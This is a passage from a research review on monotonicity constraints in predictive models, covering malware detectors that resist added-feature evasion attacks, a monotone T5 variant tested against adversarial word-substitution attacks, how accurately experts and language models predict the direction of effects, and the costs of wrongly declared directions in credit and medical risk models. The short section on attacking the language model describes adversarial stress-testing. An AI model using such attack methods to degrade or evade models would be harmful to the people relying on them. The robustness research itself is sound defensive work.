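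Gimenez and colleagues proved that a monotone detector is robust if the attacker's changes can only raise its feature values. They also proved a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one working on transformed features. The converse doesn't help anyone find good features, because the transformed feature can simply be the robust detector's own score. Its proof assumes that the attacker's changes never lower the score, while their definition of robustness requires only that a flagged program stays flagged. The proof still works if it uses the detector's yes-or-no decision instead of the score.

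Their experiments show what happens when the add-but-not-remove condition fails. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples per detector. Each detector used either a standard set of several thousand features or 40 features that the researchers picked because they expected attackers to find them hard to change. "Resisted" is the percentage of samples that no attack got past the detector.

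| Detector | Standard features: AUC | Resisted | Picked features: AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0 | 0.899 | 100 |
| Monotone neural network | 0.874 | 71.5 | 0.690 | 100 |
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0 | 0.923 | 99.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5 | 0.762 | 100 |

On the standard features, many of which attackers can move both ways, the monotone models were less accurate and no more robust. On the selected features, nearly all the resistance came from the choice of features. Constraining the trees raised resistance by one point and cut the AUC by 0.16. But the unconstrained models have no guaranteed resistance, so an attack other than the eight tested might do better against them.

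Training on examples of manipulated malware was a strong alternative. It stopped about 95% of the attacks on the standard features without reducing accuracy, but it too offers no guarantee against new attacks.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, on 224,965 Android apps. The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The table shows results against the strongest attacker, who knows the whole model. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

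| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that then evaded, % |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 100 |
| Monotone boosted trees, as in 2018 | 23.9 | 0 |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 100 |
| The same, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0 |
| New design, unconstrained | 48.1 | 96.5 |
| New design, monotone | 38.4 | 0 |

The 2018 approach still blocks every addition, but it reduced the trees' F1 score by 37%. The new design lost 20%, and its monotone version slightly outperformed the ordinary trees.

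Its main innovation is to constrain less of the model. An unconstrained network converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value at each position. If an app's features give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the result is (0.9, 0.4). Adding a harmless feature with (0.1, 0.3) leaves this result unchanged, and no added feature can lower either number. The final layer computes the score from these numbers using non-negative weights, so adding features can't lower the score.

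A partial constraint can be worse than none if the rest of the model lets added content cancel evidence that a file is malicious. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of the standard network, its F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5, and every sample it detected could still be modified to evade it. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports the same problem in a different kind of malware detector, which became robust only when both of its parts had non-negative weights. It also reports that later studies evaded the network in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), which had been constrained to resist added content.

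The remaining loss in performance comes from ignoring evidence that a program is harmless. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector has to score it at least as high, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues found that this was true of 32% of the malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when they used every feature.

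Whether the constraint is worth using depends on how often attackers adapt. In another test, attackers modified every malicious app, and the modified apps entered the monthly retraining. The unconstrained version of the new design scored 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how persistent the attackers were, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4. Without attacks, the unconstrained version scored almost 10 points higher than the monotone one. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove malicious features, and they note that monotonicity does not prevent attackers from corrupting the training data.

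### Monotone layers in a language model

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, applied the idea inside T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, which they trained to summarise text. T5 is a Transformer, so each of its layers has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the list of numbers h for each word separately. Cooper and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward parts, with

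new h = h + A⁺ × g(A × h)

Here A is a fixed matrix that converts h into scores on a few chosen axes, A⁺ converts scores back, and g is a network with non-negative weights. Because A × A⁺ leaves scores unchanged, the new scores are the old scores plus g of the old scores. Suppose one word has scores of (1, 2), another has (1, 3), and g adds (0.5, 0.3) to the first. Then g must add at least as much to the second on each axis, so the second word still scores at least as high on both.

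The attention parts have no constraint, so adding a word to the text can push any score up or down. The whole model is therefore not monotone and lacks the guarantee that the malware detectors have. Cooper and colleagues say the design tends to make the model more robust, and they tested this by experiment.

The main attack replaced up to five words or word fragments in each text and counted as a success if the model's performance worsened by more than 10%. Summary quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with a reference summary.

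| Model | Summary quality | Attack success | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% |
| Further trained, no constraint | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% |
| Further trained, monotone | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% |

The fair baseline for the 19% is the 63% measured for the model that had the same further training, although the paper's summary uses 69%. Quality fell by about 3% on these news articles and on a second data set.

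The drop from 63% to 19% is large, but it comes from 100 texts and one small model. The attack also chooses its replacements using gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the model's error. Cooper and colleagues explain the robustness by arguing that monotone layers can weaken these gradients. If so, the attack may have failed because the weakened gradients guided it poorly, and a search that doesn't use gradients might still find damaging words. They also searched for short phrases that damage any text, but this raised the error by less than 1% on all three models, so it can't answer the question.

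The unconstrained model also seems to have kept its original feed-forward layers. The constrained model's new layers differ from these in both structure and the signs of their weights, and either difference could have reduced the damage. A better control would use the same new layers with unrestricted weights. Cooper and colleagues also discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but didn't test any.

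### Is this a declared direction?

In the malware and spam detectors, a person states which way each input may move the score, but nobody does this for the language model. Cooper and colleagues propose deriving the axes from pairs of prompts in a known order, such as a mild and a severe warning about a medicine, or from separate classifiers. With prompt pairs, someone decides which prompt is stronger, but not how the stronger prompt should change the summary.

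The constraint would be the same if every axis were reversed, so that "more severe" became "less severe". Requiring higher input scores to give higher output scores is equivalent to requiring lower ones to give lower ones. But reversing a declared direction in a malware detector would let attackers lower the score by adding features.

The axes' directions relative to each other do matter. If one axis measures how severe a risk is and another measures caution, a higher severity score can't make the layer lower the caution score. A researcher who chose these axes deliberately would be declaring a direction, but only between two scores inside the model. To declare one that a user could check, the researcher would have to name an outcome, such as the amount of dangerous detail in an answer, and could then declare that adding a safety instruction never increases it. The test would have to cover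 the whole model, including attention.

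## How often do people and language models get the direction right?

People with relevant knowledge picked the right direction about two-thirds of the time in two large studies, one of sales planners and one of academics. The best language models are right about 84% of the time on published economics findings, though they may have seen some of the answers in training. Models almost never answer that a cause has no effect, so their answers are least reliable when the true effect is close to zero.

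### Agreement between the coders

When Armstrong and Collopy independently coded the 126 M-Competition series, they chose the same code 81% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues call this better than chance because two people picking at random among the five codes would agree 20% of the time. But 68% of the series had a growth code, and two coders who each assigned growth to a random 68% of the series would agree on growth for 46% of all series (0.68 × 0.68). The actual agreement is still well above 46%, but by a smaller margin than it is above 20%.

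The coders could also agree on a wrong code. Both were forecasting researchers working from the same titles, so they could easily make the same mistake. The closest measure of accuracy is the share of contrary forecasts for which the actual value lay on the declared side. That share was 81% (the same number by coincidence), based on only 20 series.

The coders often declined to answer, and only 79 of the 126 series (63%) had a clear direction. In other data sets, Armstrong and Collopy could name a direction for 22 of 26 economic and demographic series, but for only about half of a sample of consumer products. Unclear directions had not improved the six-year forecasts, so a company with thousands of products may have no usable direction for many of them.

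### Managers who adjust forecasts

For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 sales forecasts and outcomes from a drug maker, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. Software forecast each product's sales for the next month or week. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met and could change the number, for example because of a planned promotion. Overall, they changed 19% of the forecasts. The share was between 61% and 92% at the three manufacturers, and 8% and 14% in the retailer's two product groups.

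A planner who raises a forecast is in effect declaring that sales will exceed the software's figure. If sales turn out lower than that figure, the planner chose the wrong direction. Planners chose the wrong direction in about a third of nearly 12,900 adjustments. The table also gives the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) of the software's forecast and of the planners' final one.

| Companies | Adjustment | Number | Wrong way, % | Software's error, % | Final error, % |
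|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 4,013 | 34 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Manufacturers | Down | 3,392 | 28 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Retailer | Up | 3,049 | 51 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Retailer | Down | 2,409 | 21 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they got the direction right no more often than chance, and their changes doubled the error. When they lowered one, they got the direction right four times in five. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, also concludes that upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction than downward ones and much less likely to improve accuracy, and attributes this to general optimism.

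The software's errors support that explanation. When the retailer's planners cut a forecast, the software's figure was typically 22% too high, so they were correcting a real error. When they raised one, the software's typical error was zero, so there was typically nothing to correct. Planners at the manufacturers also raised forecasts by more than they cut them, by 58% on average compared with 22%, partly because a cut cannot exceed 100% and a rise has no limit.

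The data don't fit well with the idea that planners were right about promotions and wrong only about their dates. If the extra sales had arrived a month late, the next adjustment should usually have been right. At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong-way one were also in the wrong direction, as were 43% of the upward ones. Some adjustments may not have been based on market knowledge. At the retailer, a forecast equal to the latest sales was more accurate than both the software's and the planners' forecasts, so the planners may have been reacting to poor software forecasts.

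Planners got the direction right more often when they made larger changes. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size, reasoning that people make big changes only when they trust their information. At the manufacturers, 74% of large increases and 55% of small ones were in the right direction, compared with 61% and 36% at the retailer. Decreases showed the same pattern, though the difference at the retailer was small (82% and 77%). A rule that ignored small increases would have removed many of the mistakes.

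About 30% of all adjustments went the right way but too far. If the software forecasts 100, planners raise it to 130, and sales are 110, the error doubles from 10 to 20. Planners who declare only a direction can't make this mistake, which is a good reason to ask them for the direction and let a fixed rule set the size.

These success rates don't apply directly to causal forces. The planners predicted whether next month's sales would beat a particular forecast, and one month's sales are noisy enough to make a well-informed judgement look wrong. A growth code is about the trend over several years, where noise matters less.

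### Experts who predict experiments

Experiments provide a cleaner test because random assignment separates a policy's effect from everything else that changed. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, 863 academic experts made 9,295 forecasts of the effects of interventions such as psychotherapy and soft-skills training, using experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would have the larger effect, but the average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time.

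Ranking two policies means declaring the sign of the difference between them, so the result can help a forecaster decide how many experts to ask. *Golden rule of forecasting* recommends taking the majority view of at least three experts. If each expert is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 72% of the time and a majority of 30 about 95%. The real crowds of 30 did worse, presumably because experts share some mistakes. Asking more experts helps, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

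Choosing better experts is difficult. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but forecasters overestimated them on average. Academics did slightly better than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

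The finding about confidence seems to conflict with the planners' record, since their larger changes were more often right. But a planner who makes a large change usually has a specific reason, such as a promotion, while a forecaster's stated confidence may mostly reflect temperament. Armstrong and Collopy's test for a clear direction is safer than confidence alone because it also required agreement between the coders and over time.

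Some expertise helps. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an education policy experiment, and the economists' predictions were far more accurate. But knowledgeable forecasters can still be too optimistic. Ahrenshop et al. (2023), in *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, worry that forecasters expect too much from the interventions researchers test. They also found that people who considered themselves experts were especially slow to update their forecasts on new information.

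Forecasters who overestimate a real benefit still get its direction right, so optimism harms declared directions less than numerical forecasts. But the declared direction is wrong when optimism leads them to predict a benefit from a policy that does nothing or backfires.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Armstrong and colleagues say the "decay" code predicted that Simon would win his 1980 bet on metal prices. Ehrlich chose the metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and the ten-year period, so Simon could not have picked favourable terms. Holt's method projected sharply rising prices for all five.

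Simon's win on all five metals is less impressive than it looks, because metal prices depend on the same world economy and tend to move together. If each price had been equally likely to rise or fall, his chance of winning on all five would have been 1 in 32 if the prices moved independently and 1 in 2 if they moved exactly together.

The bet also can't show that decay was the right code, because a "regressing" code would have predicted the same result. The prices had been rising in the years before 1980, and a price that has just risen unusually fast may fall back whatever its long-run direction.

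Simon's claim covered any natural resource and any future date, so a fair test would repeat the bet from many starting years. Armstrong and colleagues forecast only the one decade. Someone betting on a correct decay code would still lose often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a metal's real price falls by 10% in an average decade, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The price then falls in about 60% of decades. A single win is therefore weak evidence for the code, because it is only slightly more likely if the code is right (60%) than if prices have no direction (50%). A loss would have been almost as weak as evidence against it.

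### Language models on published findings

A language model can code the expected direction of effect for thousands of series or inputs in minutes, so it is an obvious substitute for human coders. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 2,595 empirical papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each question gives a cause, an outcome and up to 100 words about the setting, such as the country and period. The model must say whether the paper found a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or a mixed result.

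In the updated 2026 version, Gemini 3 Flash came first in economics with 83.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in finance with 83.1%. Twelve commercial models averaged 73%, and seven open ones about 60%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 47%. The table shows the average accuracy of all 19 models, in per cent, by the result the paper reported.

| Published result | Economics | Finance |
|---|---|---|
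| Increase | 80 | 81 |
| Decrease | 66 | 65 |
| No significant effect | 18 | 10 |
| Mixed | 14 | 25 |
| All questions | 69 | 67 |

The models usually predicted the right direction when a study found an effect, but they also usually predicted an effect when the study found none. This scoring is a little harsh, because a study with too few observations can miss a real effect that the model predicted correctly. But *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) shows the same tendency in a separate experiment, which simulated people taking part in five psychology studies. In one of the studies, real participants showed almost no effect. Simulations based on demographic facts or short personal descriptions produced a significant positive effect, and simulations based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. Only the simulations based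 on long interviews agreed with the real participants.

Models also rarely answer that the direction is unknown. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and offered "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it for 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions. Armstrong and Collopy, who also worked with very little information, labeled 17% of their series unknown. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose "unknown" more often.

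Lee and colleagues gave three economists ten questions of each type. The economists got 36% right in economics and 70% in finance, while the commercial models averaged 56% and 92% on the same questions. With so few people and questions, this is only a rough comparison.

### Directions that change with the setting

A person or model can know the literature and still declare the wrong direction, because the same cause can have different effects in different places. Lee and colleagues matched 415 pairs of published findings about comparable causes and outcomes. In 124 pairs (30%) the two studies reported different results, and in 50 (12%) one found an increase and the other a decrease. Copying the related study's result would have been right 70% of the time, while the 19 models averaged 75%.

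Showing a model the related finding raised accuracy from 83% to 88% when the two studies agreed, but lowered it from 56% to 44% when they disagreed, because the models tended to repeat the finding they had been shown. Anyone who declares a direction by looking up the nearest published study runs a similar risk, with or without a language model.

Adding a written description of the setting raised average accuracy on 273 questions from 68% to 74%. Tripling the length allowed for each description added less than one percentage point.

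Models are weaker still on politically disputed effects. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,056 findings for which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Commercial models got the direction right for 61% of these findings and 75% of the others. Accuracy was 73% when the published result favoured intervention and 64% when it favoured markets. Of the 20 models, 17 leaned towards intervention in this way, and the gap barely shrank when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. Taking the majority answer from several models would therefore leave most of this bias in place.

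### Could the models have known the answers?

The *EconCausal* papers date from 1991 to 2025, so most of them could have been in the training data. To test this, Lee and colleagues asked each model to identify the source paper for 68 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, an author and the journal for 78% of the questions, while the commercial models averaged 23% and the open ones under 1%. Models that identified a paper were no more likely to give the right direction, but a model can also learn a finding without being able to identify its source.

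A further test used 101 pairs in which the paper to predict had appeared after August 2025. Commercial models scored 73%, down from 78% on the main set, while open models scored 70%, up from 69%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, fell from 91% to 82%. Some of its lead may therefore come from memory of published results, though the newer questions may also have been harder. The models saw a related finding in this test, so the scores don't measure how well they predict a direction unaided.

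Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoids the problem more thoroughly. Researchers often publicly register their plans for an experiment before running it. Vivalt gave these plans to models without web access and asked them to predict results that came out after each model's training data ended, excluding papers whose findings had leaked early. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers published since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082.

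Vivalt mainly scores the size of the errors. Few of the reported effects were harmful, so declaring every treatment beneficial would have been right most of the time. A high rate of correct signs would therefore mean little here, just as a growth code is an easy guess for an economic series. The models' ranges are more informative. Each model gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were also larger where the ranges were wider.

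A researcher could turn these ranges into directions by declaring a direction only when the whole range lies on one side of zero, and coding the effect as unknown otherwise. If the range is accurate, at most one result in ten should fall beyond the end nearer to zero, so the declared sign should be right at least 90% of the time. This rule would also make a language model abstain when the direction is unclear, which GPT-4o tended not to do.

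*ExAtlas* (2026) describes a system that predicts an experiment's result by combining the results of related ones. On management and psychology papers, it got the direction right for all 59 experiments that it certified as predictable in this way. The 95% interval for its true accuracy on certified experiments is 94% to 100%. The score may be perfect because the system abstains on experiments it cannot certify.

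### A forecast as a prior

Vivalt suggests using the models' forecasts as prior beliefs. A prior can carry a direction without enforcing it. Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. After an adjustment for noise in the experiments themselves, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, so a typical miss is about 0.12. A small study then estimates the effect at −0.05, with a standard error of 0.10. Weighting each number by one over its squared error gives

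(69 × 0.10 − 100 × 0.05)/169 ≈ 0.01

A hard rule that the effect must be positive would give zero, so the two methods nearly agree. If a much larger study finds −0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, the study's weight rises to 2,500 and the combined estimate is about −0.046, while the hard rule still gives zero. When the source of the expected direction is wrong a fifth or a third of the time, a prior lets strong evidence overrule that direction.

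## What happens when the declared direction is wrong?

A model given the wrong direction for an input usually loses most of the information in that input. In credit data, reversing every declared direction cut the AUC by 8.6% on average, though on the smallest data set the loss could have been due to chance. A direction can also be correct for the causal effect but wrong for prediction. This mistake is harder to handle, because accuracy tests on existing data favour dropping the direction even though it may protect people.

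### Reversing the signs on purpose

Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* tests wrong declarations by fitting XGBoost with the intended directions, without them, and with all of them reversed. In the reversed model, a higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk of default. The table gives the percentage loss in AUC compared with the unconstrained model.

| Data set | Intended directions | Reversed directions |
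|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2 | 21.2 |
| Lending Club | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 2.3 | about 3.7 |
| German consumer credit | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0.9 | 8.6 |

The Brier score worsened by 11.0% on average with reversed directions and by 3.0% with the intended ones.

A reversed constraint usually makes a model ignore the constrained input, and rarely makes it predict the opposite of the truth. If defaults fall as income rises, but the predicted risk of default can only rise with income, the best fit is usually a prediction that doesn't depend on income. The drop in AUC therefore shows roughly how much the model relied on the constrained inputs. In Give Me Some Credit, these include the borrower's record of late payments, which the four unconstrained inputs could not replace. If an unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.86,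 a 21.2% drop would lower it to 0.68 and remove about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

On the German data, with 300 test loans, the 95% interval for the loss in accuracy included zero. A lender testing on that few loans could declare every direction backwards and see no clear drop in accuracy. Koklev reversed all the directions at once, but a real lender is more likely to get only one wrong, which would be even harder to notice.

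In the Polish data, constraining the model to the reversed directions hurt its predictive performance only 1.6 times as much as constraining it to the intended ones. Koklev concludes that constraining these inputs in either direction substantially hurts performance. He also suggests reconsidering declared directions that hurt about as much as reversed ones, and by that standard some of the 41 Polish directions deserve a second look. His declaration for the Taiwan data that a larger credit limit raises the risk of default is also doubtful. Banks tend to give larger limits to customers they trust, so the limit may predict fewer defaults even if giving the same customer more credit makes default more likely.

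### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

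The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see its weight for asthma and change it to zero or to a positive number. They could have repaired the network's treatment of asthma too, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns it had learned.

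Some invented numbers show what a declared direction would do here. Under ordinary care, 10% of patients without asthma die and 15% of those with it. People with asthma are a tenth of all patients, and they all get intensive care, which halves their risk to 7.5%. A lender's or hospital's records contain only what happened under the care that people received, so the data show 10% and 7.5%. If the modeller declares that asthma can't lower risk, the best fit gives both groups the same prediction:

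0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 9.75%

| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| True risk under ordinary care | 10% | 15% |
| True risk under present care | 10% | 7.5% |
| Unconstrained prediction | 10% | 7.5% |
| Constrained prediction | 9.75% | 9.75% |

The constrained model is worse at forecasting deaths under present care. Its predicted risk is 2.25 percentage points too high for patients with asthma and 0.25 points too low for the others. Overall accuracy barely changes, with the expected Brier score rising from 0.08794 to 0.08799.

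The constrained model is safer for deciding when to withhold care. Suppose patients face the same risk of death at home as under ordinary care, and a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. With the unconstrained model, it sends home all the patients with asthma and nobody else, and their risk doubles. Out of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have asthma, and 150 of them die instead of 75. With the constrained model, the hospital keeps the patients with asthma.

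But 9.75% is still far below the 15% risk of an untreated patient with asthma. If the hospital's cut-off were 10%, it would use the constrained model's predictions to send everyone home, including those with asthma. The constraint stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but the model still can't learn the true risk, because nobody with asthma in the data received ordinary care.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the 7.5% a risk "under current care". A doctor choosing a treatment needs the risk under each option. Declaring that asthma raises risk is right for the doctor's question but wrong for the forecast, so a modeller has to decide which question the model should answer before choosing the sign.

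### When treatment and other inputs flip the sign

The bladder cancer study seems to involve the same conflict. Cancer came back in 45% of patients with the earliest stage of tumour and in 28% of those with the next stage. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* reports the same reversal in a second UK trial, so it is unlikely to be chance. More intensive care might explain the reversal, but the trial had no measure of treatment independent enough of severity to test this.

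The constraints made the model almost stop using stage, rather than predict worse outcomes at higher stages. Stage dropped to 17th in importance out of 18 inputs, and carcinoma in situ came last. The other inputs made up for the loss, so the AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance. When the researchers predicted recurrence at hospitals left out of the training data, both versions scored 0.721. However, all the hospitals took part in the same trial, so treatment may have differed little between them.

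The sign of an input's coefficient can also depend on the model's other inputs. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a study of over 17 million UK adults in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19. Policymakers in France almost excluded smokers from the groups they advised to shield. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs. This removes some of the harm that smoking does. It also distorts the comparison, because a non-smoker with lung disease is more likely than a smoker with lung disease to have another weakness, such as a genetic one, that makes covid-19 more dangerous. Smoking can therefore raise the risk of death even though its coefficient is negative.

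Van Geloven and colleagues also describe a New Zealand heart disease model that puts one woman's five-year risk at 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The likely reason is that people on the medication had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include. The predictions are therefore not a reason for her to stop taking it.

### Directions that hold over part of a range

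Some inputs raise risk at both high and low values. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the risk of death was low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range, and much higher above 40.5°C. Suppose 10% of patients have a low temperature and a 16% risk of death, 80% have a normal temperature and an 8% risk, and 10% have a high fever and a 20% risk. If the modeller declares that risk rises with temperature, the model has to pool the first two groups and predict 8.9% for both. This overestimates the risk for normal patients by less than a percentage point, but underestimates it for cold patients by almost half.

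When the turning point is known, the modeller can split the input in two, such as degrees above 37°C and degrees below 37°C, and declare that risk rises with each. Koklev lists constraints for specific ranges as future work, but this recoding works with existing software. Recoding requires knowing how the data record each value. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. The real values were all below 40 or above 120. Declaring that risk rises with heart rate would have meant treating patients with normal heart rates as if they had the slowest.

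Koklev left age unconstrained because its effect on default is often U-shaped. In medicine, the direction of age's effect depends on which patients are in the data. Among adults with pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues found that risk was flat until about age 50, rose steeply from 66 and levelled off in patients' late eighties, so a constraint that risk never falls with age fits well. In their model of hospital readmission, which included children, risk was low for newborns and higher for infants of 3 to 15 months. It then fell and did not return to that higher level until about age 45.

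An apparent turning point may also be noise. In the Taiwan credit card data, *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) finds that the default rate rises until payments are three months late, then falls between three and four months. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) reports that only 122 customers in its training data were three or more months late. If two groups of 60 customers both had a true default rate of 70%, their observed rates would typically differ by about 8 percentage points. With so few cases, it is reasonable to constrain the predicted default rate not to fall as payments get later, and doing so had only a tiny effect on accuracy.

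*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* also justifies the constraint on the grounds that rewarding people for paying later is unfair. A lender who declares a direction for that reason is setting a rule for its own conduct, so a different pattern in the data would not make the rule wrong.

### Leaving the direction open

The simplest option for a modeller who doubts the direction is to declare none. That is sensible for an input like age, where the modeller doesn't know the shape of the effect and has plenty of data. It doesn't help with asthma, because the unconstrained model predicts 7.5%.

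Removing asthma from the model gives everyone 9.75%, as the constraint does. But the pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a model could partly recover the asthma pattern from them. For this reason, the bladder cancer researchers dropped composite inputs that repeated the information on stage. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death, and suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. They would remove or edit both effects if further investigation confirmed this suspicion.

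### Soft constraints and published sizes

Strong evidence can override a soft constraint, just as it can override a prior. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty that pulls each weight towards its published range and weakens as the number of patients grows.

This fading corrects a wrong published range, but it is a drawback when the data mislead. Suppose a hospital starts from a published risk of 15% for patients with asthma and gives that figure as much weight as 100 patients. After n patients with asthma who all got intensive care, the estimate is

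(100 × 15% + n × 7.5%) / (100 + n)

The model's prediction is 11.25% after 100 patients and 7.6% after 10,000. More data of the same kind bring the model back to the dangerous prediction, so a penalty that fades as data accumulate is suitable when the declared direction is in doubt, but not when the data may be misleading.

Lai and colleagues show why fixing only the sign of an effect may be too weak a constraint. Their main model uses hard limits to predict cardiovascular deaths in a study of 6,814 US adults. High cholesterol can look protective because doctors prescribe statins to people at high risk and chronic illness lowers cholesterol. When the researchers fixed only the signs, the weights on six established risk factors, including total cholesterol, fell to zero in 63% to 85% of fits. Limits on the size of each effect, taken from published studies, kept these weights positive. The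 AUC for ten-year risk was 0.807 with the full set of limits and 0.789 with no constraints.

For lung cancer, signs alone did as well as published ranges, with AUCs of 0.710 and 0.708. The ranges seem to matter most where treatment or illness has reversed the pattern in the data. The cardiovascular model also predicted that cutting LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L would reduce deaths by 13.5%, close to the 14% found in randomised trials. They agree partly because the researchers fixed the model's core clinical weights at values from published risk equations.

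### Checking the declaration against the data

A modeller can test whether the data are compatible with a declared direction before imposing it. *A constrained regression model for an ordinal response with ordinal predictors* (2018) tried such tests on 1,000 simulated data sets with four inputs. The tests classified two inputs correctly every time. The third input's effect truly changed direction, which the tests detected in 84% of the data sets, but they accepted it as monotone in the other 16%. They classified the fourth input as increasing in 48% of the data sets and decreasing in 52%, as one would expect if it had little or no effect. For an input like that, the tests pick a direction more or less at random, so it would be better to declare the direction unknown.

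These tests measure only the predictive sign. With enough patients, they would confidently classify asthma as lowering the risk of death.

Comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one has the same limit but gives more detail. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, as the bladder cancer study shows, so Koklev recommends plotting how each model's prediction changes with each input. The modeller can see where the two disagree and decide whether to relax the constraint.

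When a model contradicts the declared direction, it helps to know whether the contradiction holds across models and subsets of the data. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network and boosted trees on the records of men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, with cancer stage. Both models broke that rule, but in very different ways, despite learning from the same data. Vallon and colleagues then surveyed clinicians about the expected directions and imposed them on the models, which lost no accuracy. Many different models can predict equally well, so an odd pattern that appears in only one of them is probably an accident of fitting. If every model and every subset of the data shows the same reversal, as with carcinoma in situ in the bladder study, the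 pattern is real and someone has to explain it before choosing the sign.

Vallon and colleagues also showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models reached their predictions for individual patients. The clinicians saw the difference more clearly for patients on whom the models differed more. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the patients on whom the models differ most.

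### A separate forecast for each action

When the causal and predictive signs conflict, a modeller can avoid choosing between them by forecasting the outcome under each possible action. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for cardiovascular disease. It sets the weights on factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol to separately estimated causal effects. One example patient has a ten-year risk of 18.7%. The model predicts a risk of 12.0% if medication lowers her systolic blood pressure to 120, 15.0% if it lowers it only to 130, and 14.1% if she takes a statin instead.

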